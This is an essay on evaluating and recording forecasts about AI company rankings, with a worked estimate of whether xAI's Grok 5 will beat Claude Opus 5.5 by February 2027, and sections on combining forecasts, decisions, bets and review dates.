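Someone who can't reveal a forecast today can still prove later what it was. The usual tool is a hash function, a procedure that turns any text into a short code. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same code. An engineer at an AI company could write down "Google will be first on Arena on 31 December, 70%", publish only the code, and release the sentence in January. Anyone could then run the sentence through the same function and check that it produces the published code.

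With five companies and 99 whole-number percentages, there are only 495 sentences of this form, and a rival could check them all against the code in under a second. The engineer should add a long string of random characters to the sentence before computing the code. The engineer should also post the code somewhere that records the date and that the engineer can't edit.

Sealing forecasts doesn't prevent selective reporting. A forecaster can seal one forecast for each of five companies, open the one that came true and stay quiet about the rest. Readers should give credit only if the forecaster announced in advance how many forecasts they had sealed and when they would open them all.

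The same method would work for evidence. Anthropic could publish the code of the unredacted METR report now and promise to release the text in two years, when its research methods will probably be out of date. Readers could then confirm that nobody had altered the text and check METR's judgement against the evidence. The prospect of that check would also give METR a reason to be careful today.

A sealed forecast is no use to somebody who has to decide this month. Of the substitutes for disclosure, only an outside review gives them anything to act on. Sealing is better for building a track record, particularly for employees who know a great deal but can't talk about it.

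### The case for disclosing less

Every forecast should include the probability, the criteria and the date, which take a few minutes to write down. The time needed to explain forecasts is a good argument against also demanding a published model for each one. At ten hours each, written reasons for a tournament of 30 questions would take 300 hours, or nearly eight working weeks, which a forecaster might do better to use for research.

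Forecasters who disclose their reasoning also attract criticism that vaguer ones escape. The *AI 2027* team published its code and got a long article with "bad" in the title, while someone who predicts superintelligence "soon" on a podcast gives critics nothing to examine. Readers can raise the objections above to FutureSearch's ranks only because FutureSearch published them. Readers make this worse if they mark down only the forecasts whose faults they can see. A fair reader should assume that an unexplained forecast has faults at least as bad as those in a typical explained one.

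Secrecy is sometimes justified. Anthropic's fear of helping its competitors is reasonable, and a trader who published every reason would soon lose their advantage. But people can't be persuaded by evidence they haven't seen, so forecasters who keep theirs private shouldn't expect others to be as confident as they are. They can at least disclose that they have private evidence and what kind it is.

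The objection I find hardest to dismiss is that some forecasters are accurate but can't explain why. If asked for reasons, they may make them up afterwards. Requiring reasons may also reward good writers, since a detailed scenario sounds more convincing than a bare number, even though each added detail makes the whole scenario less likely. These forecasters can disclose a complete, scored record instead of the method and the weights. Someone with 200 well-calibrated forecasts on similar questions hardly needs to explain the next one.

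Nobody yet has a track record of predicting which AI company will lead. Until somebody does, anyone who forecasts this without giving reasons or a probability is asking to be believed on reputation.

### A checklist

How much disclosure a reader should demand depends on what they stand to lose, but neither cost nor secrecy excuses a forecaster for leaving out the first two items.

1. A probability, attached to a question with a named source and closing time.
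2. The date of the forecast and of its newest data, in a copy the forecaster can't edit.
3. The assumption or weight that matters most, and the probability without it.
4. An earlier event that would change the probability, and by how much.
5. Every earlier forecast on similar questions, including abandoned ones.
6. Each revision, with its date and reason.
7. Any job, shares or sales that depend on the forecast or on the companies in it.
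8. For private evidence, who has examined it, what they were free to publish, and when the rest will come out.

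## Deciding how much to believe a forecast and recording the decision

On 10 November 2026, a user on X asked Elon Musk whether xAI's next model, Grok 4.8, could beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Musk said it couldn't and called Opus 5.5 a masterpiece. He added that Grok 5 should surpass it, perhaps in two or three months, according to 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 7 December. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) gives a weaker version, that Grok 5 "could overtake it within months".

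Musk said "should" and "perhaps", so if Grok 5 passes Opus 5.5 in April, he can fairly say that he never promised February. He also gave no probability, although in November 2025 he put the chance that Grok 5 would achieve artificial general intelligence at about 10%. A reader who wants to use the forecast has to define the question and estimate the probability.

### The question

Will xAI release Grok 5 by the end of 10 February 2027, and will it score higher than Claude Opus 5.5 on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index? "Release" means that any paying customer can use the model, so a test version for selected users doesn't count. Each model is scored at its best effort setting, and a tie counts as a no. Artificial Analysis has until 24 February to publish the score. If it drops version 5 before testing Grok 5, the first later version with scores for both models is used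 instead.

The February date gives Musk the full three months. The choice of index is a judgement that affects the result. In August, Grok 4.6 tied Claude Opus 5 for first place with 59 points on Artificial Analysis' separate index for agents, according to 24/7 Wall St. But Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reported that Grok 4.6 was just behind Anthropic's Fable 5 on the main index.

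Opus 5.5 scored 58 on version 5. Since then, a Google model has scored 59, an OpenAI model about 62 and another Anthropic model 65, so Musk's claim is fairly modest. A year earlier he said Grok 5 would be the smartest AI in the world by a clear margin on every measure. Test outputs that may come from an Opus 5.6 were circulating in early December, but a new Anthropic model wouldn't change the answer to this question.

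### Will Grok 5 come out in time?

xAI had planned to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026. On 7 December it was 251 days late, and 65 days remained until the deadline. The rule that estimates the chance of another sunrise from the number of past ones also works for delays. If something has failed to happen for $N$ days, its chance of happening in the next $t$ days is about $t/(N+t)$, which here is

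$$\frac{65}{251+65} \approx 21\%$$

This starting probability uses nothing except the length of the delay. Two kinds of evidence should move it.

Musk's statement is some evidence for a release by February, because he sees training results that outsiders don't. xAI has also finished rewriting its training software, which took six to eight months and explains part of the delay. But xAI had also planned the Grok 5 release date that it missed, and on 13 August Axios reported Musk's prediction that Grok 4.7 would arrive in three to four weeks and "exceed all current models". By mid-September he was rating Grok 4.7 equal to Opus 5.0, which was already out in August. A Bayes factor of 1.5 seems about right for the statement and the new software together.

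The slow progress of Grok 4.8 points the other way. In September, Musk said it would finish training that week, as IT之家 reported. Eight weeks later it had only just entered reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback on its results, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026). Perhaps Musk had meant only the first stage of training. On 7 December, eleven weeks after the September date, several versions of Grok 4.8 were still in testing. If Grok 5 needs as long between those two points, it must have finished its first stage by about 25 November. Musk has also talked about a Grok 4.9, which might come out before Grok 5, but xAI trains several models at once, so Grok 5 doesn't have to wait for the others to finish. A Bayes factor of 0.5 takes all this into account.

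A probability of 21% is odds of 0.26, and $0.26 \times 1.5 \times 0.5 = 0.195$, which is a probability of 16%.

### If it does, will it be better?

Since Opus 5.5 came out, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each released a model that beats it on the index. Musk says xAI's Grok 4.8 won't. With three successes in four attempts, the sunrise rule gives $(3+1)/(4+2) = 67\%$, or odds of 2 to 1. The sample is tiny, and including Meta or the Chinese companies could easily change the figure.

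Musk has claimed higher quality for his models than the results supported. Terzo (2026), in *SpaceX Just Unveiled Grok 4.6. Musk Calls it "Objectively #1" In AI*, reported his verdict on Grok 4.6, which was not first on the main index. His admissions deserve more trust because they go against his interests. In July, Zimmermann (2026), in *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*, quoted him as saying "I was clearly wrong", and in November he said that Grok 4.8 was no match for Opus 5.5. A Bayes factor of 0.7 reflects the gap he admits.

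The main evidence in favour is Grok 5's possible size. Musk has described models of 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), one of which may become Grok 5. Grok 4.8 has 2.5 trillion. But xAI hasn't published Grok 5's final size or the computing power behind it, and better methods can make a small model as good as a larger one. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 for this evidence gives $2 \times 0.7 \times 1.5 = 2.1$, or a probability of 68%.

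This has to be the chance that Grok 5 is better *if* xAI releases it by February, which may differ from the chance that it is better whenever it comes out. If xAI rushes to meet the date, the model could be worse. If xAI refuses to release a flagship that loses to Opus 5.5, almost any Grok 5 it releases will win, but a release by February becomes less likely.

### The answer, and which inputs matter

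Multiplying gives $0.16 \times 0.68 = 11\%$. The four Bayes factors are judgements, and so is the choice of four models to compare. The dates are facts, but relying on the delay rule is a judgement too. This is how the answer changes if one thing changes at a time:

| Change | Chance of release in time | Chance of being better | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 68% | 11% |
| Start the release estimate at 10% | 8% | 68% | 5% |
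| Start the release estimate at 40% | 33% | 68% | 23% |
| Ignore the slow progress of Grok 4.8 | 28% | 68% | 19% |
| Lower the chance of being better | 16% | 50% | 8% |
| Raise the chance of being better | 16% | 85% | 14% |
| Deadline of 10 January | 9% | 68% | 6% |
| Deadline of 30 June | 38% | 68% | 26% |

The lower starting point and the lower chance of being better give 4%, and the higher values give 28%. This range reflects how far reasonable people could disagree about the inputs, but only the single figure of 11% can be scored.

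Grok 5's release date matters far more to this forecast than the model's quality, so an hour of research is better spent looking for news of its training than debating whether bigger models are smarter.

Todd's rule of thumb, that what company heads expect in six months takes six to 18 months, offers a rough check. By that rule, "two or three months" becomes two to nine months. If every date in that range is equally likely, the chance of success within three months is one in seven, or about 14%.

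### Combining several people's forecasts

Suppose five people answer the Grok 5 question with 5%, 10%, 12%, 20% and 60%. The median, 12%, is the simplest combination. Another is to convert each probability $p$ to log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, average those and convert back. A third gives more weight to people with good records, here by counting the person who said 10% three times. The last column shows what happens if the most confident person says 99% instead of 60%:

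| Method | Result | With 99% instead of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 12% | 12% |
| Plain average | 21% | 29% |
| Average of log odds | 16% | 31% |
| Average of log odds, weighted by record | 14% | 23% |

The median ignores how extreme the highest and lowest forecasts are, which protects it from cranks and typing errors. In the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, it was clearly more accurate than the typical participant. But it also discards useful information. If a forecaster who said 60% works at xAI and has used Grok 5, the group should move its forecast a long way toward 60%, but the median would not change.

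Averaging log odds gives confident forecasts more weight than a plain average of probabilities does. Moving a forecast from 98% to 99% hardly affects a plain average, but it halves the stated chance of being wrong, and log odds reflect that. But one overconfident person can dominate the result, and anybody who says 100% makes the average infinite.

This risk showed up in the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad and experts gave it 8.6%. The plain average of these forecasts is 5.5% and the log-odds average is 4.5%. AI did achieve the result, so the log-odds method did slightly worse. It also did worse on the tournament's other three AI tests, because the more extreme forecast was further from the outcome each time. Four closely related results are only weak evidence against the method in general.

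Averaging log odds also assumes that everyone has roughly the same evidence. If people have separate evidence, the combined forecast should be more extreme than any average. The Good Judgment Project therefore moved its combined forecasts further from 50%. Doing the same with forecasts about Grok 5 would be a mistake, since nearly everyone outside xAI is relying on the same few posts by Musk.

The best evidence for weighting forecasters by their track records comes from Metaculus. In its "artificial intelligence" category, the forecast that favours users with good records did much better than the ordinary median. Such weights need to be based on long records, and equal weights are safer when those are missing. The median is a sensible default for a handful of strangers, and a log-odds average suits a group whose members have shown that their confident forecasts usually come true.

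### Correcting for past mistakes

Raising a forecast because the forecaster's earlier ones were always too low can make it less accurate. As a member of the LEAP panel, Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September, 2.9 times his forecast. Multiplying his \$225 billion revenue forecast by 2.9 would give about \$660 billion, when the original figure may already be too high.

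A correction that suits one group's forecasts can also make another group's worse. In August, the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was running at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, so a reader could reasonably expect something it predicted after 12 months to take about 15. Applying the same delay to the LEAP experts' forecasts would have made them less accurate, because those forecasts were already too slow. Speeding up the *AI 2027* timeline because most forecasters were too slow would have been just as wrong.

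Forecasters also correct their own biases. Todd says that many of his early forecasts were halfway between the faster trend that began in 2024 and the slower one before it. He corrected this by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved. A reader who adjusted the new forecasts for his old bias would have corrected for it twice. Likewise, the Grok 5 estimate already starts from a long delay, so stretching Musk's date by Todd's rule and then multiplying by 16% would count Musk's lateness twice.

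Todd points out that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, so adding a fixed number of percentage points is the wrong way to correct a forecast that was too low. A correction should be based on recent forecasts by the same people on the same kind of question. Even then, it is prudent to apply only half the correction if it rests on only a few independent results.

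### What to do at 11%

Imagine a software company that needs an AI model now and would sign a one-year contract for Opus 5.5. It could take a three-month contract instead, which costs \$10,000 more. If Grok 5 turns out to be better, the company expects that switching would save it \$150,000. The short contract is worth its price if

$$p \times 150{,}000 > 10{,}000, \quad \text{that is, if } p > 6.7\%$$

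At 11%, it has an expected gain of \$6,500. But the break-even probability of 6.7% is within the 4% to 28% range, so the decision depends on the inputs, and it would be worth looking for more news about Grok 5's release.

The company could also buy nothing until February, at a cost of \$60,000 in lost work. That makes sense only if the probability is above 40%, which is outside the estimated range, so the company can reject this option without refining the estimate.

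The short contract can also pay off if Musk is wrong. It is just as useful if Google or OpenAI makes a better offer, or if Anthropic cuts its prices. If there is a 20% chance of an equal saving from any of these, the flexibility has at least a 20% chance of being useful, even if Grok 5 never appears. The argument about Grok 5 then no longer affects the decision. Options like this are often worth more than a better forecast, so the company should look for one before it spends a week refining its 11% estimate.

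### Bets

Two people who disagree can bet. Suppose one gives Grok 5 a 60% chance and the other 11%, and they agree that the sceptic will pay \$70 if the answer is yes and receive \$30 if it is no. The believer expects to gain $0.6 \times 70 - 0.4 \times 30 = \$30$, and the sceptic expects to gain $0.89 \times 30 - 0.11 \times 70 = \$19$. They have to agree on a precise question first, and the bet gives each of them a reason to check the evidence again. If the sceptic used 28%, the top of the range, instead of 11%, the expected gain would be only \$2, which is a good reason to keep the stake small.

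How much a bet reveals about someone's confidence depends on their wealth and other interests. Zimmermann's article carries a video about Musk becoming the world's first trillionaire. Losing \$1 million would cost a trillionaire the same share of their wealth as 10 cents costs someone with \$100,000, so it would hardly discourage a careless claim. Ordinary people may refuse a large bet that they believe is in their favour because they can't afford to lose it. A shareholder in SpaceX, which owns xAI, might bet against Grok 5 as insurance while hoping it succeeds.

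Delay is a much bigger problem for distant forecasts than for this one. At 5% interest, setting aside \$70 costs about 60 cents over 65 days but \$15 over four years, which is most of the sceptic's expected gain.

The other person may also not pay. If there is a 10% chance that the believer loses and then disappears, the sceptic's expected gain falls from \$19 to about \$16. They can solve this by leaving both stakes with a third party they both trust. This doesn't help with bets on catastrophes, where the winner may be unable to collect.

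### Review dates and the record

A forecast needs review dates, because otherwise people tend to revise it only when the subject is in the news. For Grok 5, 10 January is a natural choice. Suppose there is a 15% chance that selected users will be testing the model by then. The forecast should rise to about 45% if they are and has to fall to 5% if they aren't, because the weighted average must equal the current forecast of 11%: $0.15 \times 0.45 + 0.85 \times 0.05 = 0.11$.

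The record should keep the two parts of the forecast separate. If Grok 5 comes out in January and loses to Opus 5.5, the forecaster was too pessimistic about the date and too optimistic about the model. Recording only the combined 11% would obscure both errors. If Grok 5 doesn't come out in time, only the release forecast can be scored, because the 68% was never tested.

This is the software company's completed entry. Later revisions go below it with their own dates, and nobody edits the original:

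| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date of forecast | 7 December 2026 |
| Claim | Elon Musk, 10 November 2026: Grok 5 should surpass Claude Opus 5.5, perhaps in two or three months |
| Question | Will any paying customer be able to use Grok 5 by the end of 10 February 2027 (Eastern Time), and will it score higher than Claude Opus 5.5 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, version 5? |
| Special cases | Best effort setting for each model. A tie is a no. Score published by 24 February, otherwise void if Grok 5 is out. If version 5 is gone, use the first later version with both models. |
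| Probability | 11% (range 4–28%) |
| Parts | Release in time 16%; better if released in time 68% |
| Calculated inputs | 251 days late and 65 days left, giving 21%; three of four companies past Opus 5.5, giving 67% |
| Judgements | Bayes factors of 1.5 (Musk's statement and new software), 0.5 (slow Grok 4.8), 0.7 (the gap Musk admits) and 1.5 (size) |
| Most important input | The starting chance of release. At 10% the answer is 5%, and at 40% it is 23%. |
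| Comparison forecast | 14%, from stretching Musk's date to between two and nine months |
| Decision | Three-month contract for Opus 5.5. On Grok 5 alone, this is right above 6.7%. |
| Interests | The company already uses Claude and owns no shares in Anthropic or SpaceX |
| Reviews | 21 December: is Grok 4.8 on general sale? 10 January: are selected users testing Grok 5? If yes, 45%; if no, 5%. |
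| Brier score | 0.79 if yes, 0.01 if no |
| Log score | 2.21 if yes, 0.12 if no |
| Outcome | To be filled in by 25 February 2027 by someone who didn't make the forecast |
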